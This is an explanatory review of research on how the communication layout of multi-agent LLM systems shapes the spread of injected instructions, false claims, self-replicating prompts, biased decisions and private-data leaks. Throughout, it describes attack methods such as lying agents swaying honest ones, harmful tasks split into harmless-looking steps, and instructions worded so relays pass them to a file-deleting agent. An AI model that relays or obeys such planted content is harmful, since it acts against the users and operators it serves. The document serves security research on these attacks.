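# How the communication topology of agent networks shapes the spread of malicious information

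## Agent networks as graphs, and three kinds of malicious content

The communication topology of a group of AI agents is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Agents that work together read each other's output, so a planted instruction or false claim that reaches one agent may spread to others, and the topology limits where it can go next. Researchers have been comparing common topologies under attack since 2024, and their rankings of safe and unsafe topologies conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how each team connected its agents, what it planted in the network, and what it counted as harm.

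*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describes an AI agent as software in which a large language model plans and carries out its own actions to pursue goals set by people. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a base model, a role, a memory and a set of tools such as a search engine. Memory and tools matter most for the spread of malicious content, because memory can keep a message after the conversation in which it arrived has ended, and tools let the agent act on it.

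Agents can message each other directly, or they can change something that others will later read, such as a file or a message board. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) includes both routes in its definition of a multi-agent system. It also describes the security of these systems as non-compositional, meaning that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system.

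### The shapes

Researchers represent these systems as graphs, with each agent as a node and each channel as an edge. An agent's degree is the number of channels it has. A hub has far more channels than most agents, and a leaf has only one. The path length between two agents is the fewest channels a message must cross to get from one to the other.

Six agents, A1 to A6, are enough to show the usual shapes. Every channel in this table carries messages both ways.

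| Shape | Who talks to whom | Everyday example | Channels | Longest path | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A1–A2–A3–A4–A5–A6 | A document goes from researcher to writer to editor and on down the line | 5 | 5 | 2.33 |
| Ring | The chain, plus a channel between A6 and A1 | The last editor reports back to the researcher | 6 | 3 | 1.80 |
| Tree | A1 with A2 and A3; A2 with A4 and A5; A3 with A6 | A manager, two team leads and three workers | 5 | 4 | 2.13 |
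| Star | A1 with each of the others | An orchestrator and five workers who never talk to each other | 5 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Fully connected | Every agent with every other | Six reviewers in one group chat | 15 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Heavy-tailed | A1 with A2, A3, A4 and A5; A2 with A6 | A popular forum account whose contacts mostly know nobody else | 5 | 3 | 1.87 |

Four of the six shapes have five channels, but they differ a lot in reach. In the chain, four agents have to pass on a message from A1 before it gets to A6. In the star, A1 is the hub and writes to A6 directly, and only the hub has to pass on a message from one leaf to another. A heavy tail means that most agents in a large population have a handful of channels and a few have very many, so six agents are too few to show one. Network scientists call a network with a heavy tail scale-free when its degrees follow a power law.

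Channels often run one way only, and then an agent has an in-degree (how many agents it reads) and an out-degree (how many read it). Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, a study of how biased decisions spread, illustrate this with a hiring system of three agents. A1 screens résumés and sends its verdict to A2, an HR assistant, and to A3, the hiring manager. A2 and A3 also write to each other. Nobody writes to A1. An adjacency matrix records all this by putting a 1 wherever the agent in the row sends to the agent in the column:

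| Sender | to A1 | to A2 | to A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum of an agent's row is its out-degree, which is 2 for A1, and the sum of its column is its in-degree, which is 0 for A1. A false claim planted at A3 can therefore reach A2 but never A1, while one planted at A1 reaches both other agents in one step. For large networks, the matrix's largest eigenvalue, called the spectral radius, helps to set the epidemic threshold, the transmission strength below which an outbreak dies out.

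Papers differ on whether the rows of the matrix represent senders or receivers. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of layouts under attack, puts senders in the rows, as above, while Zhou and colleagues put receivers there. The choice makes no difference when every channel is two-way, but anyone who applies the wrong convention to the hiring system will conclude that A1 only receives messages.

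The names of the shapes are also unreliable. *Topology Matters* (2025), a paper on private data leaking between agents, separates a pure star, where all traffic between leaves goes through the hub, from a star whose leaves also form a ring. Yu and colleagues list only a "star" and report its network efficiency as 0.833, where efficiency is the average, over all pairs of agents, of one divided by the path length. A hub with five leaves would have an efficiency of 0.667 if the leaves did not talk to each other and 0.833 if they formed a ring, so their star is very probably the denser shape. "Mesh" is used even more loosely. In Chataigner and colleagues' mesh, each of five agents reads three others, while other authors use the word for any group of peers without a coordinator.

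A graph also doesn't capture timing, so Chataigner and colleagues describe a system by its graph, the order in which agents speak, and the rule that produces the final answer. In their star, the hub speaks first, the four leaves respond, and the hub speaks again and decides. A bad answer from a leaf can sway the hub, but the run ends before that answer could reach any other leaf.

### What the attacker sends

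Papers tend to use one phrase, such as "malicious information", for everything an attacker might send. It helps to separate injected instructions, false claims and harmful requests, because each depends on a different failure by the agent.

An injected instruction is text planted in a web page, file or message that an agent mistakes for a real instruction. Agents are vulnerable to this because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of the field, call the failure "instruction boundary collapse". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, argues that the technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from other content, and that training a model to favour real instructions only adds the distinction on top.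 An injected instruction may go no further than the first agent that obeys it, but a self-replicating prompt also makes the agent pass the text on.

The effect of topology depends on how malicious content is copied. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, note that in some earlier demonstrations a shared memory stored the planted text word for word, so it was copied without any agent having to be persuaded. They studied the harder case, in which each agent has to adopt an idea and then choose to spread it. Six agents shared a coding project, and one of them, the seed, had the idea in its system prompt and could only send direct messages. Some ideas spread well when the seed could message every other agent. When it could message only one agent, which could in turn reach the rest, adoption was low, and spread usually failed at the second hop.

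Spread also depended on the idea. Enthusiasm for whale conservation spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while the harmful ideologies generally spread only among those running Gemini. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. These "mind viruses" are something between an instruction and an argument, so a bare injected command may not spread the same way.

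An agent can spread a false claim without obeying any instruction. It only has to believe the claim and reason from it, so the wording can change as the claim spreads. Chataigner and colleagues replaced some agents' answers with a verdict based on gender and a crude justification for it. They then read later justifications from one model, Qwen3-8B, in cases where a correct prediction had flipped towards the bias. Agents now treated evidence such as education or capital gains as insufficient to predict a high income for a woman, though it had been enough before. Some explicitly rejected reasoning from gender but still reversed their decision. A filter that looked for the original sentence would have missed these justifications.

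Agents also weigh a claim against what else they know. Yu and colleagues put one lying agent among five honest ones and let them exchange answers for ten rounds. Averaged over five network shapes, the honest agents' accuracy on simple factual statements fell by 18.2% from their first, independent answers. On multi-step maths problems, where an agent can check the working, it fell by 3.2%. The same networks almost never went wrong when the task was to say whether a statement was a stereotype. This need not contradict Chataigner and colleagues' result, because recognising a stereotype is a different task from judging a person's income after another agent has given a stereotyped verdict, and the two studies used different models.

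A harmful request is a task that a safe model should refuse, usually from the user. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested only harmful requests, not injected prompts or hostile agents. A single GPT-4o agent with a web browser completed 10% of 100 harmful tasks. When the same model worked as an orchestrator with four specialists, each able to perform one type of browser action, the system completed 31%, and refusals at the planning stage dropped from 75% to 45%. The researchers attribute this to each specialist seeing only one harmless-looking step, such as filling in a form, while no agent judges the whole task. The specialists lack the context that would have led them to refuse, so the harm occurs without one agent infecting another.

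The effect therefore depends heavily on the task and the model. In the browser tests, the star completed more harmful tasks than the chain (31% against 16%), while in code generation the chain was far worse (42.5% against 17.5%). GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3% in the browser tests however Hagag and colleagues divided the roles. Openly harmful text, by contrast, seems to spread poorly. Yu and colleagues surrounded one normal agent with five jailbroken ones, all running GPT-3.5-Turbo, and an automated moderation tool gave the normal agent's output a harmfulness score of 0.097, against an average of 0.920 for the others. This was a small test of an old model, but the result fits the idea that safety training catches openly harmful content.

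### What studies count

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieves its goal, but studies define that goal differently. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), a study of attacks that enter through web content, counts a success only if the planted content produces its intended effect after several hops. Zhou and colleagues use the same term for the proportion of agents that behave maliciously or wrongly, which measures how many agents are compromised. They also distinguish between agents the attacker controlled from the start and "infected" agents that behaved well at first but went wrong later.

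Other teams measure the fall in accuracy. Yu and colleagues, for example, average accuracy over the honest agents after each round. Papadopoulos and colleagues count infected agents. At the end of a run, a language model reads each agent's memory file and scores it from 0 to 3 for signs of the planted idea. Only a score of 3 counts as infected, so a partly persuaded agent is recorded as uninfected. Another measure is the quality of the final output, which may be the group's answer, a decision about a person or a finished piece of work. Hagag and colleagues track harmless tasks alongside harmful ones, because a system that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.

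The choice can reverse the conclusion about a single run. Suppose six agents discuss a yes-or-no question. A1 is the attacker and argues for the wrong answer. The other five start with the right answer, but A2 and A3 switch to the wrong one by the end.

| What the researcher counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Honest agents who switched | 2 of 5, or 40% |
| Accuracy of the honest agents | Down from 100% to 60% |
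| Majority vote of the honest agents | Correct, 3 to 2 |
| Majority vote with the attacker included | Tied, 3 to 3 |
| Final report, if A3 writes it | Wrong |

Chataigner and colleagues give real examples of this. When they replaced the answers of four of the five agents in a mesh running Qwen3-8B, individual agents changed 10% of their later decisions, but the majority vote changed in only 5% of cases. In a chain running Gemma-4-12B, the attack flipped up to 20% of the final decisions, but the usual fairness score, which compares error rates for men and women, barely changed. This was because the flips either affected both groups alike or cancelled each other out.

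### Four facts to ask of any experiment

Readers of a topology experiment need to know where the attacker is in the network, which way messages flow, which agent gives the final answer and what the authors measure.

The attacker's position in a network can matter as much as the network's shape. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* describes a chain of seven agents in which the attacker's content enters at the first agent and the last one carries out the action, so the content has to survive six hops. If it entered at the sixth agent, it would have to survive only one. Comparisons between shapes often change the attacker's position without mentioning it. The centrality scores Yu and colleagues report for their attacker suggest that it sits at the end of the chain but at the hub of the star, which makes it hard to say how much of the difference between the two is due to shape.

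Two experiments use the word "chain" for different setups. In Chataigner and colleagues' chain, messages go one way, and each agent speaks once, seeing only what its immediate predecessor wrote. Yu and colleagues' efficiency figure is consistent with two-way channels, and their agents keep revising for ten rounds. The chain was the most accurate shape on two of Yu and colleagues' three question sets, but among the most easily swayed in Chataigner and colleagues' later study. Both findings can be right because the setups differ.

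Chataigner and colleagues decided the final answer by majority vote in their fully connected and mesh networks, but took it from a single named agent in the star, chain and ring. The vote therefore accounts for some of the apparent safety of dense networks, though probably not all of it, since individual agents in those networks also changed their decisions less often. Yu and colleagues have no final answer and instead average over the honest agents.

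The measured effect of an attack has to be compared with a baseline, because language models give different answers from one run to the next even when nobody interferes. Chataigner and colleagues measured this variation by comparing runs without any attack, and found it substantial for three of their six model set-ups. Only changes beyond that level can be attributed to the attacker.

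## The first comparison of five network shapes

In October 2024, Yu and colleagues published a comparison of five network shapes, each with one lying agent among five honest ones, and concluded that highly connected networks are more vulnerable. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published a revised version in July 2025, which covered more models and shapes and also concluded that larger systems are more vulnerable. Their results support each conclusion only in part.

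### How the agents exchange answers

Real systems pass messages in many different ways. The researchers replaced these with a single rule, which they call RelCom, so that they could compare shapes under the same conditions. All agents in the main experiment run GPT-4o-mini, and the rule works like this:

1. Each agent answers the question alone. It writes an answer, its reasoning, and a summary of under 100 words that serves as its memory.
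2. Each agent collects the latest answers and reasoning of the agents it can read.
3. Each agent sees the question again, next to its own previous answer, its memory and whatever it has collected, and writes a new answer, new reasoning and a new memory.
4. The group repeats steps 2 and 3 until every agent has answered ten times.

The first answer counts as round 1, which leaves nine rounds for revision. All the agents revise at once, using what their neighbours wrote in the previous round, so a claim can cross only one channel per round. If the attacker is at one end of a chain, its argument can't affect the agent at the other end before round 6.

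The honest agents have instructions to weigh what others write and to change their answer only if the reasoning seems valid. The attacker must defend an assigned wrong answer as its own opinion and explain what is wrong with everyone else's reasoning. The group works through 153 true-or-false statements (Fact), 127 multiple-choice common-sense questions (CSQA) and 113 multi-step maths problems (GSMath).

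One published exchange, from a fully connected group with two attackers, illustrates how agents yield to attackers. The statement was that, according to the first law of thermodynamics, energy cannot be created or destroyed. An attacker objected that this was misleading because it omitted that energy changes form. An honest agent first answered correctly, but by round 4 it had accepted the objection and switched to "false". By round 10 it was defending "the reference answer", a phrase it had picked up from the attacker.

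This kind of quibble may have succeeded easily on the Fact set. The prompt that generated the statements asked only for correct ones, so the right answer is presumably always "true". If so, the test measures how easily an attacker can talk an agent out of something true. Persuading an agent to accept an invented claim might be harder or easier.

The attacker also didn't always defend the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues found that in the chain, ring and star, its accuracy on Fact rose by an average of 36 points in the second round and then settled at around 50%. An attacker that never gave up the wrong answer would have scored zero. The researchers take the rise as a sign that honest agents partly correct the attacker, which seems fair, but it also means the attack was weaker than one by a committed agent, which never changes its view.

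### Accuracy in each shape

The table gives the average accuracy (%) of the honest agents in round 10. The first column of results comes from a run on Fact in which all six agents were honest.

| Shape | Fact, no attacker | Fact, one attacker | CSQA, one attacker | GSMath, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.68 | 84.18 | 65.35 | 83.72 |
| Ring | 91.83 | 78.17 | 61.42 | 83.89 |
| Tree | 92.59 | 75.03 | 57.48 | 83.01 |
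| Star | 92.92 | 66.80 | 53.54 | 84.78 |
| Fully connected | 93.46 | 80.39 | 58.27 | 85.84 |

On Fact, the network's shape hardly matters without an attacker. With an attacker, the chain ends 9.5 points below its attack-free level and the star ends 26.1 points below its attack-free level. The star's score also falls from 95.03 on its first answers to 66.80, a drop of about 28 percentage points, which the abstract reports as a relative decline of 29.7%.

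The fully connected group comes second on Fact despite having the most channels. It lost 4.45 points in the first exchange, twice as many as the chain, which left it behind the tree. It overtook the tree one round later and stayed ahead of every shape except the chain. An attacker that reaches everyone at once does its damage early, so stopping the study after one exchange would have produced a different ranking.

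On the maths problems the order changes almost completely. The fully connected group does best, the star second and the chain fourth. Despite the attack, the fully connected group's accuracy rose from 87.08 to 89.56 over the first two exchanges, because agents share correct working through the same channels as the wrong answer. It then fell to 85.84.

I wouldn't put much weight on the maths ranking itself, though.

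The five shapes end within 2.8 points of each other. Their first answers, given before the agents read any messages, differ by 1.1 points. The researchers report variances of around 10⁻³ over three runs. If those are on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about three points, which is more than the 2.8-point spread. The gaps on Fact are much too large for noise of that size to explain.

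### Bias and harmful content

In the bias test, the agents had to say whether 103 stereotypes were true, while the attacker defended them. With one attacker, final accuracy was at least 99.8% in every shape. With two, the tree did worst, at 95.15%. The honest agents also influenced the attacker a little. Its accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the fully connected group but never exceeded 10.9% in the tree.

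That resistance is more a property of GPT-4o-mini than of networks in general. For the ACL version, Yu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1-70B, and the honest agents' accuracy fell from 96.22% to 69.27% in the chain, from 95.14% to 72.70% in the tree and from 96.22% to 70.30% in the fully connected group. They say the other models behaved similarly, but these drops are hard to reconcile with their description of the systems as almost impervious to bias. They report no Llama run without an attacker, so some of the drop may come from the discussion itself. Either way, the shape made little difference.

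In the test with harmful content, five jailbroken agents failed to draw harmful text out of the one honest agent. But only the attackers received the harmful request, while the honest agent was asked to take part in a discussion, which may partly explain its clean output. The published result also covers only the fully connected group, so it can't be used to rank the shapes.

### Density or the attacker's position

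Yu and colleagues attribute the results on Fact and CSQA to connectivity, arguing that misinformation spreads more intensely where there are more channels. The fully connected group clearly does not fit this explanation, and neither does the tree, which did worse than the fully connected group on both sets despite having only five channels, the same number as the chain.

The paper's own statistics support this. The paper compared the accuracy ranking with network efficiency using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau was −0.20 on Fact, −0.40 on CSQA and +0.80 on GSMath. Better-connected networks tended to do slightly worse on Fact and better on maths.

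The same statistics make it possible to work out where the attacker was. The star's layout follows from its network efficiency. In a star whose leaves talk only to the hub, five of the 15 pairs of agents are one step apart and ten are two steps apart:

(5 × 1 + 10 × ½) / 15 = 0.667

If the five outer agents also form a ring, ten pairs are one step apart and five are two steps apart:

(10 × 1 + 5 × ½) / 15 = 0.833

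The published value is 0.833, so the "star" has ten channels.

The second statistic, eigenvector centrality, scores an agent by the scores of its neighbours. Each agent's score, multiplied by the spectral radius λ, equals the sum of its neighbours' scores. Let h be the hub's score and r the score of each outer agent. The hub has five outer neighbours, and each outer agent has the hub and two others:

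λh = 5r and λr = h + 2r

Together these give λ² − 2λ − 5 = 0, so λ = 1 + √6, or about 3.45, and h is about 1.45 times r. Scaling the six scores in the usual way, so that their squares add up to 1, gives 0.544 for the hub and 0.375 for an outer agent. The published score for the attacker is 0.544, so the attacker is the hub. In a star without the outer ring, the hub would score 0.707.

The third statistic, which the researchers devised and called attack path vulnerability, is the share of sender–receiver pairs with a shortest route that uses a channel out of the attacker. For a hub attacker with an outer ring, this is 15 of 30 pairs, or 0.500, which again matches the published value. The only published value that counting doesn't reproduce is the ring's. The count gives 11 of 30 pairs, or 0.367, but the paper reports 0.400.

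The same calculation suggests where the attacker sits in the other networks. In the chain, a score of 0.232 fits an agent at the end, since the inner agents would score 0.418 or 0.521. In the tree, a score of 0.512 fits the root. All positions are equivalent in the ring and the fully connected group.

| Shape | Channels | Attacker's position | Honest agents next to the attacker | Average distance to the attacker | Fact accuracy |
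|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | End | 1 | 3.0 | 84.18 |
| Ring | 6 | Any | 2 | 1.8 | 78.17 |
| Tree | 5 | Root | 2 | 1.6 | 75.03 |
| Star with outer ring | 10 | Hub | 5 | 1.0 | 66.80 |
| Fully connected | 15 | Any | 5 | 1.0 | 80.39 |

Accuracy falls steadily down the first four rows as the attacker gets closer to the honest agents. The number of channels doesn't explain that order, because the tree has fewer channels than the ring. The researchers changed both the layout and the attacker's position from one shape to the next, so the main experiment can't separate their effects.

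The star and the fully connected group allow a cleaner comparison, because in both the attacker writes directly to all five honest agents. They differ only in the channels among the honest agents, with five in the star and ten in the fully connected group. The extra channels made the network safer here, as the fully connected group ended 13.6 points higher on Fact, 4.7 higher on CSQA and 1.1 higher on GSMath.

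Yu and colleagues report a tau of −0.90 between the attacker's centrality and accuracy on both Fact and CSQA, and they count the negative correlation as a failure of the metric. But a more central attacker would be expected to do more damage, so a good measure of danger should correlate negatively with accuracy. They prefer their own attack path measure, for which they report taus of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.30 on the three datasets. Recomputing these from the published values gives −0.70, −0.50 and −0.30, so the signs in their table don't follow a single convention. Five shapes are too few for either measure to prove much, but with both, accuracy tends to fall as the attacker's position improves.

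The October 2024 version also contradicts itself about distance. In the abstract, the researchers write that networks with greater average distances from the attacker are safer, but in the discussion they list a smaller average distance as the second "trait" of a safe topology. Their evidence in the discussion supports the abstract. Agent 6, which is next to the attacker in the ring and five steps away in the chain, was about ten points less accurate in the ring. The trait is very probably a slip. The researchers dropped both statements from the ACL version.

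These results don't prove that the attacker's position mattered more than the network's shape. In a small test in the ACL version, moving the attacker off the star's hub recovered only about two points, though this result needs to be read alongside later experiments on hub and leaf attackers. Density still isn't a good explanation. Two shapes added in that version, a layered network of six agents and a grid of nine, ended at 85.23 and 85.57 on Fact, slightly above the chain, even though a chain has the fewest channels possible in a connected network of six agents.

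### Larger groups and more attackers

In the ACL version, Yu and colleagues replaced the trait about distance with one about size, and introduced the term "Security Bottleneck" for their finding that adding honest agents helps little and can hurt. Their main example is the star network on Fact, where they report accuracies of 75.03 with five honest agents, 74.88 with seven and 71.1 with nine.

The first of these numbers is the tree's result in the main table, where the star's is 66.80. Likewise, the series the researchers give for the tree starts at 78.17, which is the ring's result. If the starting values are wrong, the star went from 66.80 to 74.88 and then 71.1, a gain of 4.3 points with four more honest agents, and the tree gained 7.5 points. The researchers call 74.88 the star's "peak", which makes sense only if the starting values are wrong. If the labels are wrong instead, the tree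 lost about four points and the ring gained. In both cases, the claim that larger systems are more vulnerable is shaky.

The evidence on extra attackers is much clearer. With two attackers among the six agents, accuracy on Fact was 81.37 in the chain, 71.73 in the ring, 63.40 in the tree, 58.50 in the fully connected group and 57.03 in the star. The fully connected group lost almost all of its advantage over the star. On maths it dropped from first place to third, and its accuracy fell from 89.38 with no attackers to 44.25 with five attackers and one honest agent.

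The chain held up best, but the attackers' positions may also explain some of this. In the published examples with two attackers, the attackers are the first two agents. If the same was true in the chain, they were next to each other at one end, and only one honest agent could read either of them directly. In the tree, the same numbering would make the attackers the root and one of its children, so two leaves would receive messages only from an attacker. That would fit the tree's last place on maths, at 68.14.

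### The models

These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and the choice of model made a larger difference than the choice of shape. When Yu and colleagues ran the Fact test on Claude 3 Haiku, the chain was again the best and the star the worst, but their final accuracies were only 28.57% and 9.43%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The order of the other three shapes changed, with the tree now ahead of the fully connected group and the ring. Later sections cover newer models, which may be easier or harder to mislead.

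## Chains: what happens to a message at each relay

The chain did well in Yu and colleagues' comparison, but other researchers found it the most fragile arrangement they tested. Both results arise because an agent in a one-way chain reads only what its predecessor wrote. Malicious content can get lost or altered at every relay, so less of it reaches the far end, but an agent that does receive it hears from nobody else who might contradict it.

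### Reach falls with every hop

Suppose each agent in a one-way chain passes malicious content to the next with probability p. The probability that the content survives k hops is then pᵏ. In a chain of six agents, content planted at A1 must make five hops to reach A6, so if p is 0.8, the probability of reaching A6 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Small changes in p matter a lot in a long chain. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the five-hop probability to 0.59, while at p = 0.5 it is only 0.03.

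This calculation assumes that every hop is alike and that each agent gets one chance to pass the content on. If the agents talk for several rounds, they get more chances. Two independent attempts at 0.8 give a 0.96 probability of success per hop, which raises the chance of reaching A6 to about 0.82. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, because a model that ignored a message once will probably ignore it again.

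*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested the closest real counterpart to this example, a self-replicating prompt that travels through agents' memories and the documents they write for each other. Among agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 35% of outbreaks survived to the second hop and 18% to the third. The researchers estimate that an outbreak continues at each hop with a probability of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.85), which halves the surviving share every 2.2 hops. The drop between the second and third hops is steeper than that, which suggests that the rate varies along the chain. Outbreaks often ended because an agent with the prompt in its memory wrote a document that left it out. The attack was stronger when an outside service restored the prompt at every hop.

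Private data also fades with distance. In *Topology Matters*, one agent holds personal details in its memory, and an attacker elsewhere in the network tries to extract them over ten rounds of conversation. With the target at one end of a six-agent chain running Llama-3.1-70B, the share of details that the attacker recovered depended heavily on how far away it was:

| Channels between target and attacker | Details recovered | Compared with one channel fewer |
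|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.80% | – |
| 2 | 13.46% | 62% |
| 3 | 6.41% | 48% |
| 4 | 3.53% | 55% |
| 5 | 1.28% | 36% |

Each extra channel roughly halved the leak, as the multiplication rule predicts for a transmission probability of about 0.5. The last figures are based on very little data, because the test set contained 104 details, and 1.28% of 104 is between one and two details.

The chain's agents could exchange messages in both directions for ten rounds, but the repetition didn't help the attacker much, because across the shapes tested most of the leakage came in the first three or four rounds. A second route of the same length didn't help either. In a ring of six agents, two routes of three channels each connect agents on opposite sides, and the attacker there recovered 6.09%, against 6.41% at the same distance in the chain.

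Distance mattered less for models that leaked little to begin with. Averaged over the attacker's and target's positions, six GPT-4o-mini agents leaked 4.08% in a chain and 4.27% when fully connected, while Llama agents leaked 12.95% and 25.32%.

### Why a relay weakens a message

A relay can weaken a message without dropping it. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, observed this in chains of three agents. Each chain either combined GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash or used one of these models for all three agents. The agents judged whether 32 Taiwanese officials should be removed from office in the 2025 recall votes, on a scale from −1 (against recall) to +1 (for it). All three read the same background evidence from Wikipedia and the officials' Facebook pages. The first agent also read ten real social media comments,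 most of them in favour of recall, and passed its verdict and reasons down the chain.

The comments moved the first agent's verdict by 0.171 towards recall. The second agent's verdict moved by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, less than half of the first agent's shift.

Hsu and colleagues explain this by what the receiving agents already knew. They had asked each model for its verdict on the background evidence alone, and in 366 of 576 handoffs the receiving agent's own verdict differed from the one it was given. In those cases the agent changed the verdict 42% of the time and on average moved it about a quarter of the way back to its own. The change was larger when the two verdicts were further apart. Agents repeated the verdict they received 76% of the time when it came from a copy of the same model, and 53% of the time when it came from a different model.

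Most of the influence came from the reasons. In a separate comparison, with each agent's own verdict as the baseline, the later agents moved by 0.097 when they received both the verdict and the reasons, by 0.067 with only the reasons, and by 0.021 with only the verdict and a confidence score. Yet only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons repeated a claim from the comments. The comments seem to have worked by making the reasons more negative in tone.

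This experiment suggests that a chain weakens influence most when every agent has evidence of its own. However, it covers one political topic with one run of each condition, the first agent's susceptibility varied fourfold between models, and nobody designed the comments to survive the relay. *Contagion Networks* (2026) reports an even steeper decline for a non-malicious influence, a preference that one agent picks up from the way another evaluates its work. About 1.3% of the original effect remained after three hops.

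### Content that changes as it travels

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested longer chains than those in their coding project. Two agents meet, exchange messages and then lose their conversation history, keeping only what they saved in files. Each newly infected agent then meets agents that have never seen the planted idea. The researchers ran the same number of conversations at every hop, however many agents were infected, and recorded the share that succeeded. In the diagram that explains the method, one of six conversations succeeds at the third hop, a rate of about 16%.

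The measured rates were much higher. An automated process evolved instructions to carry out an action, such as creating a file that advertises a cryptocurrency. The infection rate fell slightly at the second hop, then stayed roughly constant.

Even if the infection rate is the same at every hop, an attack is less likely to reach agents further down the chain. The rate at each hop counts only conversations that start from an infected agent, so it corresponds to p and not to pᵏ. The seed agent infected 61% of the agents it met. Among agents infected later, 88% had stored the text in the file that shapes their own system prompt, and those succeeded 55% of the time. The other 12% had stored it elsewhere and succeeded 17% of the time. The combined rate after the first hop was about 50%. If each agent met only one other, the chance of reaching the fifth agent after the seed would be about 4%. If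 each infected agent met more than two others, the number of infected agents would tend to grow.

Only 1% of the seed's conversations failed because it didn't try to spread the text, compared with 23% for agents that had stored the text in their system prompt. Infected agents that had found project files from an unfinished earlier task often went back to that project and did not pass the text on.

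Unlike actions, some ideologies kept spreading just as well over ten hops while losing their original content. A message about AI rights lost its position on rights and became a "Chain of Minds" whose members treat each other as real. An argument for American dominance started from the claim that agents depended on American technology and ended as a note that they depended on the Linux system they ran on. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this to agents merging the message with the default personality in their files and retelling it in their own words, often in a form that the next agent would find easier to accept.

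A defender therefore can't tell from the infection rate whether an attacker succeeded. A self-spreading text may reach the last agent in a chain even if the attacker's goal was lost on the way.

Some biases could pass through a relay even if it rewrites every message. *Thought Virus* (ICML 2026) studies subliminal prompting, in which text that seems unrelated to a concept makes a model favour it. The researchers prompted one agent in a network of six this way and tested two topologies. The paper describes the bias as "weakening but persisting", and the other agents continued to mention the concept more often than usual. They may also have become less truthful on a multiple-choice test.

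### Why self-replication matters in a chain

An attack that works on one agent usually contains a goal and some means of getting the agent to accept it. A relay may pass on the goal but leave out the means. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) call this "toxicity disappearing" in *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*.

The agents in this study have separate memories and talk in pairs. When one agent asks a question, the other answers from the most relevant item in its memory, and the first agent saves the answer. The attacker's memory contains false items, such as the wrong answer to which restaurant is best, each with a string of text that makes the item likely to come up in a search. In a six-step test, a model answered from such an item, then repeatedly from its own previous answer. By the third step, the item had lost the advantage the string gave it and came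 up no more readily than irrelevant text. Its ability to mislead a model that read it faded more slowly and had not disappeared by the sixth step.

In networks of 20 agents running Llama-3-8B, this loss weakened the attack much more in sparse topologies. The table gives the peak share of test questions that agents answered with the attacker's choice, averaged over groups with different proportions of well-informed agents.

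| Shape | No attack text | Attack text that doesn't copy itself | Attack text that copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 13.32% | 20.69% | 44.20% |
| Star | 14.38% | 19.99% | 38.94% |
| Fully connected | 16.84% | 69.47% | 90.52% |

Compared with how often agents choose the attacker's answer by chance, the ordinary attack added only about seven percentage points in the chain, and the self-copying version added about 31. In a fully connected group of 100 agents, self-copying raised the success rate from 32.25% to 85.18%. These are peak values over 150 rounds, so they may overstate how many agents were misled at the end.

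Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, show more directly why self-replication matters in a chain. The first agent reads an email, PDF or web page containing the attack, and the agents after it have roles such as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. Depending on the version, each agent sees either the complete message history or only part of it, from its predecessors. Lee and Tiwari compare a prompt that copies itself with one that makes the first agent pass on a single instruction.

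When agents shared the whole history, the attack could succeed without every agent cooperating, because a later agent could read the planted text even if the one before it had ignored it. With limited history, one agent that failed to pass on the text broke the chain. In this setting, self-replicating attacks were about 20% less successful than with a shared history, and attacks that didn't copy themselves had difficulty spreading past two agents. Without self-replication, the first agent repeats the instruction and the second obeys it, but nothing makes the second pass it to the third.

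Self-replication isn't always an advantage. Stealing data required agents with different tools to cooperate. When the agents shared a history, the non-replicating attack did better by an average of 8.48% as the number of agents grew. Lee and Tiwari think that copying the prompt gave each agent one more task to get wrong.

Agents with a shared history form a chain only in the order they speak. If A6 can read what A1 wrote, A1 has a direct channel to A6, and having more agents between them offers little protection. These experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the success rates may not carry over to newer models, but the effect of the shared history doesn't depend on the model.

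### From an exposed agent to a privileged one

Attackers often target one particular agent. A browsing agent may read a malicious web page but have no permission to delete files, while the agent that manages files never reads the web. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, two existing attacks succeeded between 36.7% and 76.7% of the time against single agents, but never got any of three multi-agent systems to carry out harmful actions such as deleting a file.

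The researchers examined one of these failures in LangManus, whose layout is roughly a chain. A malicious pop-up influenced the browsing agent, but its instruction spread no further. They then planned a path from the browsing agent through a supervisor and a planner to the file manager, and worded the instruction to look like a normal part of the task so that each relay would pass it on. The instruction reached the file manager, which deleted the target file. Attacks routed this way succeeded between 40% and 78% of the time on the three systems under five topologies, and 85% of the time on two real applications. The attackers knew nothing about the topology beforehand, but could work it out from the systems' answers to ordinary queries.

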